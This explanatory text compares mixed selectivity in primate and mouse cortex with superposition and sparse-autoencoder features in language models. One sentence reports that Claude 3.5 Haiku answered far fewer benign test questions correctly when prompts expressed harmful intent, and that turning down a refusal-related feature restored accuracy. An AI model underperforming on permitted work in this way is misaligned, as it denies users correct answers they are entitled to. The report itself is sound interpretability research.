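The dimensionality of a set of population responses is the smallest number of axes needed to specify all the points. The light, tone and sum cells give three axes, but their four responses lie at the corners of a flat parallelogram, which has two dimensions. The product cell moves one corner off that plane, so the responses span three dimensions. A flat boundary can separate any of the corners of this solid from the rest.

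Shattering dimensionality measures how many yes/no groupings of the conditions a linear readout can learn. Four conditions have 2⁴, or 16, groupings. With cells that only add, a readout can learn 14 of them, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With the product cell as well, it can learn all 16. In these counts for noiseless cells, the gap widens quickly with more variables.

| On/off variables | Conditions | Possible groupings | Groupings that adding cells support |
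|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |

No animal needs all 65,536 groupings, and most of them are arbitrary, but having them all available means the animal does not have to know in advance which ones it will need. When the rule changes, only the readout weights have to change.

In a review of this theory, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) conclude that highly specialized neurons give low-dimensional responses. This holds for cells specialized for one variable. But a population with a separate cell for each combination of variables is even more specialized, and it has the highest possible dimensionality, though it needs far more kinds of cell.

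Nonlinear mixing can arise without careful wiring. A neuron that adds equal inputs from the light and the tone, and fires above its resting rate only when the total is larger than either input alone, behaves like the product cell. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulated networks of 1,000 randomly connected units. In 99.9% of the units, the response to one task variable depended on another.

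### Monkeys remembering two objects

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Fusi and colleagues tested the theory on recordings from 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one object and, after a short delay, another. It had to remember both objects and their order through a second delay. In some blocks of trials the monkey then judged whether a new sequence matched the old one (recognition). In others it was shown three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in their original order (recall). The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with two kinds of test there were 24 conditions.

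Many cells responded to combinations. One fired when object C came first, and fired more strongly in recognition blocks than in recall blocks. Another fired mostly when object A or D came second, but only in recall blocks and only after object C.

The researchers also tested whether the population could identify the kind of memory test if no single cell did so on average. A cell might fire more in recall blocks when the first object was C, and more in recognition blocks when it was D, so that its averages for the two kinds of block are equal. The researchers added noise that made these two averages equal for every cell but kept the differences between individual conditions. A decoder that used the whole population could still identify the kind of test. Its accuracy was at chance at the start of the trial, when the monkey had no objects to remember and there were no combinations of object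 and test for the cells to respond to, and it rose as the monkey saw more objects.

Dimensionality here is the base-2 logarithm of the estimated number of groupings of the conditions that a linear readout could learn and apply correctly to trials left out of the training. There were 2²⁴ possible groupings, about 17 million, so the maximum dimensionality was 24. During the second delay, the recorded cells came close to this maximum, while simulated cells with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise stayed below 8, or fewer than 256 groupings.

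The figure of 24 depends on an extrapolation. For populations larger than 237, the researchers made extra cells by relabelling the objects, for example by treating a cell's responses to A, B, C and D as responses to B, D, A and C. They checked that this did not add dimensions artificially, but the method assumes that the unrecorded cells mix the variables in the same ways as the recorded ones, with no preference for particular objects.

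A typical cell was active in many of the 24 conditions, and the most selective cells contributed little to the dimensionality. The researchers therefore ruled out another explanation for the high-dimensional responses, that each cell fired in just one condition.

The monkeys made enough mistakes to analyse only in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, and only for 121 of the cells. On correct trials the dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12, and on error trials it was much lower. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys had not forgotten the objects. The difference in dimensionality almost disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of each cell's response, but remained when they removed the linear part.

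Rigotti and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mixing is fragile. A cell that multiplies its inputs also multiplies irrelevant ones, such as a passing distraction, so its response to the same condition varies from trial to trial. Their data can't show whether the loss of mixing caused the mistakes or a lapse of attention caused both.

The monkeys' task did not require exclusive-or, but *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports one that did. Mice saw two cues in succession, and the combination determined whether they should turn left or right. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried on average 86% less information about the correct direction on error trials than on correct ones. The loss in V1 was smaller. The mice took about the same time on both kinds of trial, so the errors were probably not just lapses of attention.

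### Trying a readout in new conditions

High dimensionality can keep what a readout learns in one condition from carrying over to another. Suppose a readout of the light, tone and product cells learns to detect the light while the tone is always on. Switching the light on raises the responses of the light and product cells from 10 to 30, so the readout weights them equally. Their sum is 60 with the light on and 20 with it off, so the threshold is 40. With the tone off, the sum when the light is on is 30 + 10, exactly at the threshold, so with any noise the readout misses the light half the time.

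The outcome is worse with a separate cell for each combination, because the readout learns weights only for the two cells that fire when the tone is on, and neither of them responds when it is off. A readout of pure or linearly mixed cells avoids this problem because the light has the same effect on those cells whether the tone is on or off.

A weaker product cell allows a compromise. If its rate rises by only 5 spikes per second instead of 20, the readout trained with the tone on relies mainly on the light cell and works well with the tone off. All 16 groupings are still available, but a readout for exclusive-or has to multiply the product cell's rate by −8 instead of −2, which makes its total about three times as noisy if each cell has the same amount of noise.

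In 2020 Silvia Bernardi, Marcus Benna, Fusi and colleagues looked for this compromise in monkeys. For each of four pictures, the monkey had to either hold a button or release it, and a correct response earned a reward for only some of the pictures. Two contexts had opposite rules, and the context switched without warning. After seeing a few pictures under the new rules, the monkeys responded correctly to the rest, so they had inferred that the context had changed.

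Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions. The researchers trained a linear readout to identify the context using only some of the pictures, then tested it on the others. They called its accuracy on the held-out pictures cross-condition generalization performance. The usual test of a decoder uses new trials from the same conditions, and the one-cell-per-combination code would pass it easily. The eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the same test can be run on each split by leaving one condition out of each group during training.

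Context passed the test in the hippocampus and in two frontal areas, even before the picture appeared, when the monkey could know the context only from earlier trials. A linear readout could also learn many of the other splits. The responses therefore had enough structure to allow generalization while remaining irregular enough to support many rules.

The balance can also shift during a trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal cells responded only to number or only to the decision, and others to mixtures. The population first represented the numbers in detail, along with their order, and then the decision along a few dimensions that did not depend on the numbers. A decoder that read "same" or "different" from this later activity also worked for pairs of numbers that were not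 in its training data.

In 2024 Hristos Courellis, Ueli Rutishauser and colleagues reported a similar experiment in 17 people with implanted electrodes. The patients learned by trial and error which of two buttons went with each of four pictures. Occasionally, all the correct buttons reversed without notice. A patient who understood this could infer from one mistake that the answers for the other three pictures had changed too. Some patients made this inference in some sessions but not in others.

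The researchers recorded 2,694 neurons in the hippocampus, the amygdala and several areas of cortex. The hippocampus was the only area where a readout of the hidden context and a readout of the picture both generalized in the same population, and this happened only in sessions in which the patients made the inference. Some patients worked out the rule themselves and others needed the experimenters to explain it, but the resulting geometry was similar in both groups.

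This ties the geometry more closely to behaviour than the monkey experiment does, because patients failed to make the inference in some sessions. But patients who make the inference may also be more attentive or less tired, and the recordings can't separate these possible causes. The result agrees with that of Bausch and colleagues, whose readout of the question also generalized to new pictures.

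### Eight variables in 43 regions

Dimensionality and generalization depend on the geometry of the population's responses, so rotating those responses in activity space would leave both unchanged. They therefore don't show whether neurons come in distinct types, which depends on how individual cells are tuned. Mixed selectivity doesn't show this either. If half of a region's cells combined the light and the tone in one fixed way and the other half in another, every cell would be mixed, but the region would still have two types.

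The largest test so far used recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all trained mice on the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drink of water by turning a wheel to move the pattern to the centre. The pattern appeared on the left in 80% of trials in some blocks and on the right in 80% in others, so the mouse could expect the pattern on one side before seeing it.

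Posani, Wang and colleagues described the analysis in a 2024 preprint, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and covers more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the cortex, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026).

For each neuron, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted its firing on each trial from eight variables: the kind of block, the side and contrast of the pattern, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisking and licking. The effect of each variable could change during the trial. To avoid fitting noise, they built these changes from a small set of time courses shared by all the neurons, with separate weights for each neuron. They then summed each variable's effect over time to get a profile of eight numbers per neuron. They excluded neurons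 whose firing the regression barely helped to predict.

If a region contains distinct types of neuron, their profiles should form clusters in a space with one axis for each variable. A standard algorithm divided each region's neurons into clusters, and a silhouette score measured how well separated the clusters were. If *a* is a neuron's average distance to the others in its cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, its score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. A neuron deep inside a tight cluster scores close to 1, and one on the border between two clusters scores about 0.

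The score alone is weak evidence of separate groups, because the algorithm always finds clusters. If neurons lie evenly along a line and the algorithm cuts the line in half, the average score is still about 0.63. Posani and colleagues therefore generated many random datasets with the same number of neurons, averages and covariance between the variables, but without separate groups. They ran the same algorithm on these datasets and counted a region as clustered only if its real score was higher than the scores from the random data.

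Only primary sensory areas, where signals from the eyes, ears or skin first reach the cortex, passed the test. Elsewhere the profiles formed one continuous cloud. Clusters did appear when the researchers combined neurons from several regions, because regions differ in their average profile. Regions with stronger anatomical connections also had more similar profiles (correlation 0.45). Lorenzo Posani compared the result to a map of voters, in which areas lean clearly one way but each contains a mixture of opinions.

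The researchers also derived a mathematical link between clustering and geometry. A thousand neurons that fall into three groups of identical cells have only three different response profiles, so their responses can't fill more than three dimensions. Clustering therefore limits dimensionality, and the researchers found that dimensionality rose from sensory areas to those further from the senses. Their measure, based on principal component analysis, depends on how evenly the variance is spread over the axes.

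Shattering dimensionality, by contrast, was above 90% of its maximum in every region, including the clustered sensory ones. The product cell that rises by only 5 spikes per second helps explain how both results can be true. It adds little variance, so it hardly affects the principal component analysis, but it allows a readout to make every grouping. Cells within a cluster can differ in the same small ways. The final title, *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy*, drops the preprint's phrase "always high-dimensional" and fits the findings better.

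The finding that no clusters exist outside the sensory areas is less certain than that of high separability. The sample averaged about 330 neurons per region before exclusions, which is enough to detect large groups but not rare ones. A type that made up 2% of a region would contribute six or seven cells, and cells as selective as the concept cells in the human hippocampus might easily go unnoticed. Summing effects over time also hides differences in timing, so a cell that follows the pattern briefly and one that holds it in memory can end up with the same profile. On average, the eight variables explained only 16% of the variance in firing.

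Choice and wheel movement are also nearly the same variable, since a mouse makes its choice by turning the wheel. If the regression misattributes activity between them, neurons that specialize in one or the other would look like a continuous mixture. This should matter less for variables that are easier to tell apart, such as contrast and licking.

### Evidence for distinct types

Some experiments outside the sensory areas have found distinct types of neuron. In 2019 Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported them in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a frontal area involved in judging value. The rats' choices depended on a smell and on the size of the reward on offer. An automatic method sorted the cells into groups, and each group matched one quantity in a model of the rats' decisions, such as how confident the rat should be. The researchers also identified cells that send signals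 to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and found that these cells represented only the overall value of the choice.

That link to anatomy is the best evidence for types, because the researchers defined the cells by where they send their signals, not by the responses to be explained. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* mentions a 2021 study that supports the finding. By contrast, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland found in 2014 that cells in the rat's parietal cortex mixed choice and sensory signals and did not fall into groups.

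Liam Paninski, a senior researcher on the mouse study, told The Transmitter that studies reporting specialized cells often used a single electrode, which is biased toward the most active cells. That bias explains some of the older reports, but not why cells with a known target in the striatum should all represent the same thing.

The mouse recordings include the orbitofrontal cortex and show no clusters there, so the disagreement is partly about the same region, though the species and tasks differ. The rats had to weigh the size of the reward against the evidence from the smell, while every correct response by the mice earned the same kind of reward. If some cells specialize in value and others in confidence, the mouse task gives them little chance to respond differently, because value hardly varies. Benjamin Hayden of Baylor College of Medicine pointed The Transmitter to his group's research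 on risky choices, which varied the value of the options and found that value was spread over a diverse population instead of a distinct group of value cells.

Testing a single simple task can reject the claim that cells in most regions specialize in one of its variables, but it cannot show that a region has no distinct types of cell, since two types may respond alike in that task and differently in another. Adding variables would not fully solve this problem. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* reports that prefrontal cells change how they handle sensory signals when the task changes, so a group found in one task may not exist in the next. Fusi himself does not rule out that neurons respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations.

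Neurons might also form types based on what they do with information instead of which information they carry. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* describes an experiment in which Yuma Osako and colleagues had mice judge whether two tones were the same. While a mouse waited for the second tone, a group of prefrontal cells held the first one in memory. After the second tone, the same group held the mouse's planned action. Cells in the parietal cortex held only the tone.

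The prefrontal cells would count as having mixed selectivity by the measure used on the 43 regions, since they respond to both a tone and an action. But they acted as a group with a single function, short-term storage. If such groups are common, cells that are grouped together in one task should stay grouped in another, even if what they represent changes. Testing this requires recording the same cells during several tasks. Fusi's team plans to repeat its analysis with other tasks and is already working with Rutishauser's group to see whether human neurons also lack distinct types.

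## Features and neurons in language models

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Like cells in the prefrontal cortex, single neurons in these models often respond to mixtures of things, but no experimenter chose the mixtures, as one might choose an object and a rule. One neuron in a small model built by the AI company Anthropic responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

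Researchers call a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things polysemantic. The most popular explanation for such neurons is that language models represent far more things than they have neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several of them.

### Embeddings and feature directions

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word in its vocabulary. Each layer adds to these numbers, depending on the preceding words, so by the middle of the network the list represents the word in its context. Both the embedding and the later list are points in activity space.

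Differences between embeddings often have a meaning. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a point close to the embedding of "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so one direction represents gender.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) built a general account on results like this. Each feature, a property that the network represents, has a direction in activity space. The activity of a layer is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength *x*ᵢ of its feature.

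Defining a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined it as any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give an example of several features in one embedding. The embedding of "tie" is approximately a sum of directions for its different meanings, including the item of clothing and the result of a competition.

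The individual numbers in an embedding have no special status, because rotating every embedding and undoing the rotation in the weights applied to them would leave the model's output unchanged. Neurons inside a layer are different, because their nonlinear functions encourage, but don't force, features to line up with single neurons.

### Distributed, polysemantic or in superposition

A layer with two neurons could represent two features, whether a text is in French and whether it contains computer code. In the simplest arrangement, French activates only neuron 1 and code activates only neuron 2. If the two feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, French produces the activity (0.71, 0.71) and code produces (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 2 then responds equally to French and code, and neuron 1's activity rises for French and falls for code, so both neurons are polysemantic.

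Like the earlier rotation of the animal and size neurons, this one loses no information. The two directions are still at right angles, so a linear readout with rotated weights recovers both features, even for code with French comments.

A representation is distributed if each thing it represents involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many things. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, but whether they seem related depends partly on what the researcher knows. For example, the concept cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren would look polysemantic to someone who didn't know that both actors appeared in the *Rocky* films. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap, meaning they aren't all at right angles, and a single decoder can still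 recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. If a layer has more features than neurons, some of their directions must overlap.

| Example | Distributed | Polysemantic neurons | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for French, one for code | No | No | No |
| The same features rotated by 45 degrees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motor cortex cells tuned to reach direction | Yes | No | No |
| Five features in two neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

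Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because they can arise by accident even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Victor Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and that training may not separate them.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues found better evidence in 2023, in the early layers of real language models. No single neuron reliably picked out a particular two-word phrase, but the summed activity of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from other phrases that contained one of its words. Each of the three also responded to unrelated phrases. Superposition should produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to count the features and compare their number with the number of neurons. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much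 of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition rather than other causes.

### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely, using artificial data whose features they knew. Each input was a list of feature strengths, which were usually zero and otherwise random numbers between 0 and 1. The network multiplied the list by a matrix of weights to get the activity of a smaller number of neurons. It then used the same weights to estimate the original strengths, adding a constant to each estimate and setting negative results to zero. Training reduced the squared error, with errors on more important features counting for more.

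With five features and two neurons, the network represented more features when each was present less often. When the features were always present, it represented only the two most important, in directions at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

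The corners are numbered 1 to 5 in order. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of cos 72°, or 0.31. Directions two corners apart are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.81. Projecting the activity onto a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. Here are the readings when every feature present has a strength of 1.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
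|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Suppose a decoder reports every feature whose reading is above 0.31. Neighbouring features overlap by 0.309, just below this threshold, so the decoder is right when only one feature is present. It is also right when features 1 and 2 are both present, because neighbours raise each other's readings. When features 1 and 3 are present, however, it misses both and reports feature 2, which is absent.

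A better decoder would not necessarily help. Features 1 and 3 together produce the activity (0.19, 0.59), the same activity that feature 2 produces alone at a strength of 0.62. If strengths can vary, the two inputs are indistinguishable.

### Why sparsity matters

The mistakes happen only when at least two features are present at once, and as features become rarer, these overlaps become rare much faster. If each of the five features is present independently 10% of the time, always at full strength, the pentagon decoder gets the list of features wrong for about 4% of inputs. A network that devotes its two neurons to two features misses at least one of the other three for 27% of inputs. If each feature is present only 1% of the time, the error rates fall to 0.05% and 3%. The trained network's task is harder because it also has to recover the strengths, which is part of why it drops three features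 when all five are always present.

Decoding features in superposition also depends on a threshold. In the simplest case, one feature raises a single neuron's activity and another lowers it. A decoder that treats positive activity as one feature and negative activity as the other fails only when both are present and cancel out. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout without a threshold recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The linear readouts that worked in motor and visual cortex would therefore miss much of what such a neuron represents.

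Two neurons are also an extreme case, because a plane has little room for directions that barely overlap. Two random directions in a space of *m* neurons typically have an overlap of about 1/√*m*. With 1,000 neurons this is about 0.03, and the space can hold 10,000 or 100,000 directions with overlaps of about that size. If 20 other features are present, their contributions to a reading partly cancel and add an error of about √(20/1,000), or 0.14, to a signal of 1. With 200 present, the error is about 0.45, and no threshold reliably separates present features from absent ones.

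Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved conditions under which a readout with a threshold can identify exactly which features are present. For randomly chosen combinations of features, the number present at once can grow almost in proportion to the number of neurons, provided the overlaps are small and evenly spread. If the readout must work for every possible combination, that number can grow only as the square root of the number of neurons.

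### Sparse autoencoders

In the small network, the directions can be read off the weights. In a language model nobody knows the features or their directions, and the usual way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, records the activity **a** of one layer at each word, and trains a second network to reproduce these vectors. That network has one hidden unit for each candidate feature, usually many times more than the layer has neurons. Unit *i* has an activity

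*f*ᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ · **a** + *c*ᵢ),

and the output is a sum of directions,

**â** = **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights **e**ᵢ, the directions **d**ᵢ and the constants to minimize

|**a** − **â**|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ |**d**ᵢ|.

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total activity of the hidden units, so that most of them are zero for any given word. The penalty includes the length of each direction because otherwise the network could avoid it by making the activities tiny and the directions very long.

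In the pentagon, feature 2 at a strength of 1 gives the same activity as features 1 and 3 together, each at a strength of 1.62. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the penalty is 1 for feature 2 alone and 3.24 for the pair, so training favours the sparser option.

The trained autoencoder provides a set of directions and, for each word, a short list of the directions in use and their strengths. It does not name the features, so a person or another language model has to look at the passages that activate a feature most and guess what they have in common. Researchers also choose the number of features before training, so an autoencoder with a million hidden units is no evidence that the model has a million features.

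### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024, sparse autoencoders had worked mainly on small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Their three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million hidden units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the units were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

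One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activity from text. It responded more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The feature resembles a concept cell in responding to both pictures and words. When the researchers fixed its activity at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

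Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active for a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not for the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero. When the researchers raised its activity while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set its activity to a large negative value while the model read code with an error, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the error.

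These features were not simply copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activity. Using short descriptions, another Claude model also predicted the activity of 100 random features much better than the activity of 100 random neurons.

However, the two famous features are selected successes. Templeton and colleagues could check that a concept was reliably present when its feature was strongly active, but found it much harder to measure how often a feature was inactive when its concept was present.

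### Tests with known answers

Autoencoders are hard to judge because nobody has a list of the model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 features present on average. They gave four current types of autoencoder the right number of hidden units and level of sparsity, and counted a feature as found if some learned direction had an overlap of more than 0.8 with it.

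When all the features were equally common, three of the four types accounted for about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, which allows only a fixed number of active units for each input, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as seems likely in real text, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance. The fixed-number type found 43% of the features, and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

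In real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that learn less. One version kept its directions **d**ᵢ at their random starting values, another kept the weights **e**ᵢ random, and a third kept each direction's overlap with its starting value above 0.8. Training adjusted everything else as usual. On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the restricted versions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones.

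| Test | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This weakens the comparison between features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, because a direction that has barely moved from a random start can also get a good description. But a direction can learn a lot while keeping an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random start. One made of 0.8 parts of its random start and 0.6 parts of something learned meets that limit, and can have an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have an overlap of 0.02.

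The survey by Shi and colleagues adds other reasons for caution. In the other layers that Korznikov and colleagues examined, all the autoencoders scored about 0.5 on the editing test, so it could not distinguish between them. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test on GPT-2, in which the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something, and the researchers tried to change its answer by editing a few features. Autoencoders with random directions did much worse than trained ones.

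Some of the standard scores are unreliable. David Chanin (2026) tested a popular set of benchmarks on artificial data. One benchmark, meant to measure how cleanly features separate two concepts, ranked a perfect autoencoder, which used the true directions and exact strengths, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

### Features that the penalty distorts

The sparsity penalty can also lead an autoencoder to learn the wrong features, even when the true ones are simple. Suppose one feature is present for every word beginning with S, another is present for the word "short", and their directions are at right angles. If the autoencoder has one unit for each feature, both units are active for "short" and the penalty is 2. If the direction of the "short" unit becomes the sum of the two directions, that unit can reconstruct the activity alone. The sum has a length of 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41, and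 the S unit is inactive for "short".

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in Gemma-2-2B. A unit that responded to words beginning with S did not respond to "short", while a unit for that word carried the information about its first letter. Someone who looked only at the passages that most activated the S unit would see words beginning with S and miss the exception. A newer design, which also trains small subsets of its units to reconstruct the activity on their own, reduced the measured absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05.

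Absorption happens even though the two directions do not overlap, so it is a fault of the method and not evidence against superposition. An autoencoder can also split one feature into many. Makelov and colleagues generated data with two features and found that a randomly built autoencoder with 1,000 units had a lower combined error and penalty than the best autoencoder with two units.

### Detecting and changing concepts

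Autoencoder features have done poorly against simpler methods when the researcher already knows what to look for. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in two models. Directions fitted to labelled examples detected concepts better than autoencoder features did. One such direction is the average activity for text with the concept minus the average for text without it. The researchers also compared ways to make the model write about a concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking the model to do so scored 0.89, using the difference of averages scored 0.24 and using autoencoder features scored 0.17. Later work raised the autoencoder score considerably by choosing the features more carefully, but asking still worked better.

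Adam Karvonen and colleagues got more favourable results with models trained on records of chess games, where the positions of the pieces provide known answers to check features against. On a measure of how well single features identified properties of the board, the best autoencoders scored 0.48. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11, so the features reflect what the model had learned. Linear readouts trained on labelled positions scored 0.98, so the autoencoders captured only about half of what the readouts did.

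Researchers have also used features to make useful edits to models. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a classifier of professions that had learned to rely on gender. When a person picked out the irrelevant features and switched them off, the classifier's accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24% to 76%, whereas switching off random features made no difference. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions in a test correctly, but only 48% when the prompts also expressed a harmful intent. Turning down one feature related to refusal raised this to 93%.

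The two sets of results are compatible. A labelled direction is better for finding something specific, but a researcher can fit one only after deciding what to look for. The autoencoder produced a candidate feature for errors in code in Claude 3 Sonnet without anyone having to suspect beforehand that the model represented them. Each candidate needs a separate experiment to test whether it matches a unit that the model uses.

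### Noise and interference

Population codes in the motor and visual cortex instead have many more neurons than things to represent. The 180 V1 cells in the worked example all carried information about one angle. Each cell's spikes were unreliable, but the cells' redundancy let a decoder average out much of the noise. Two neurons representing five features have no such redundancy.

The errors also have a different source, interference between features. The pentagon network has no noise, so the same input always gives the same two numbers. Its decoder makes the same mistake every time features 1 and 3 occur together, so averaging over repeated inputs does not help.

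| | Cells tuned to one angle | Features in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons compared with things represented | Many more neurons | More features than neurons |
| Main source of error | Random variation in spikes | Other features present at the same time |
| Effect of repeating the input | Reduces the error | Changes nothing |
| Condition for accurate reading | Noise that a decoder can average or subtract | Few features present at once |

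More neurons help in both cases, by a similar rule. Averaging four times as many independent cells halves the error, and giving a layer four times as many neurons halves the typical overlap between two random directions, which halves the interference from each feature present.

Interference also resembles the most damaging kind of noise in visual cortex, which moves the population response in the same direction as a real change of angle. When feature 3 is present, it moves the activity partly along the direction of feature 1, and a readout of feature 1 cannot distinguish this from feature 1 itself. But the interfering feature is part of the signal, so a decoder that uses all the directions and the fact that few features are present can often identify those features and subtract their effects. Shi and colleagues report that such a decoder needs a number of neurons roughly proportional to the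 number of features present at once. A single linear readout that must work for every combination needs nearly the square of that number.

This sparsity differs from that of a sparse code, in which few neurons are active. In superposition, few features are present, but each may involve most of the neurons, so the activity can look dense. An autoencoder rewrites this dense activity as a sparse pattern over features.

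Some brain areas may need superposition less. By the figures in Bowers's argument, the human medial temporal lobe has far more neurons than there are familiar kinds of object. The ratio of neurons to features could be different if the brain also has to represent events, relations and contexts, since nobody knows how many features those would add.

### Polysemantic neurons and mixed selectivity

Polysemantic neurons closely resemble prefrontal cells with mixed selectivity, but Shi and colleagues distinguish them in their survey by what the mixing achieves. Nonlinear mixed selectivity lets a linear readout pick out combinations such as exclusive-or, while superposition lets a fixed number of neurons represent more separate features.

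In the pentagon network, neuron 1 computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If it points along feature 1, its activity is *x*₁ + 0.31*x*₂ − 0.81*x*₃ − 0.81*x*₄ + 0.31*x*₅. This is linear mixed selectivity by the definitions used for the prefrontal cortex, so superposition does not bring the benefit that Fusi and his colleagues claim for mixing unless a nonlinear step follows.

The inputs differ too. In the prefrontal experiments, every variable has a value on every trial, since there is always some object and some rule. In language, most features are absent from any given sentence, and superposition relies on this sparsity.

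Mixing signals in each neuron can make the separate signals harder to recover. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma (2015) analysed how precisely a decoder could estimate each of two stimuli from a population in which every cell responds to a weighted average of both. In their calculations, mixing reduced precision more than either halving the cells' responses or doubling the variance of their noise relative to the mean. Their decoders had no threshold to remove interference, and both stimuli were always present. The same population could still classify combinations of the two stimuli very well, so mixing can help a brain area that has to act on combinations, even though it hurts one that has to represent each stimulus separately.

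## Word meaning in the human hippocampus

Embeddings represent a word's meaning as numbers, which neuroscientists can compare with the activity of neurons. Patients with electrodes implanted for epilepsy can listen to stories as easily as look at pictures, and a podcast contains thousands of words. Much of this work comes from Benjamin Hayden and Sameer Sheth's laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston.

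### Distances between words

Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while patients listened to stories (*A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, 2025; published in full in 2026). Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories. The team then used representational similarity analysis, with words in place of images, to test whether words with similar embeddings produced similar population responses.

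Similar words produced similar population responses when similarity was measured with contextual embeddings such as BERT's, but more different responses when it was measured with Word2Vec. BERT, a language model, works out a new vector for a word each time from the surrounding words. Word2Vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector for both rivers and money.

The relation also reversed for contextual embeddings among words with very similar meanings. Franch and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus makes its responses to near-synonyms more distinct so that noise does not cause one word to be mistaken for another. They also found that words with more meanings produced a wider range of responses. Oxford Talks' *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension* gives "bank" as an example.

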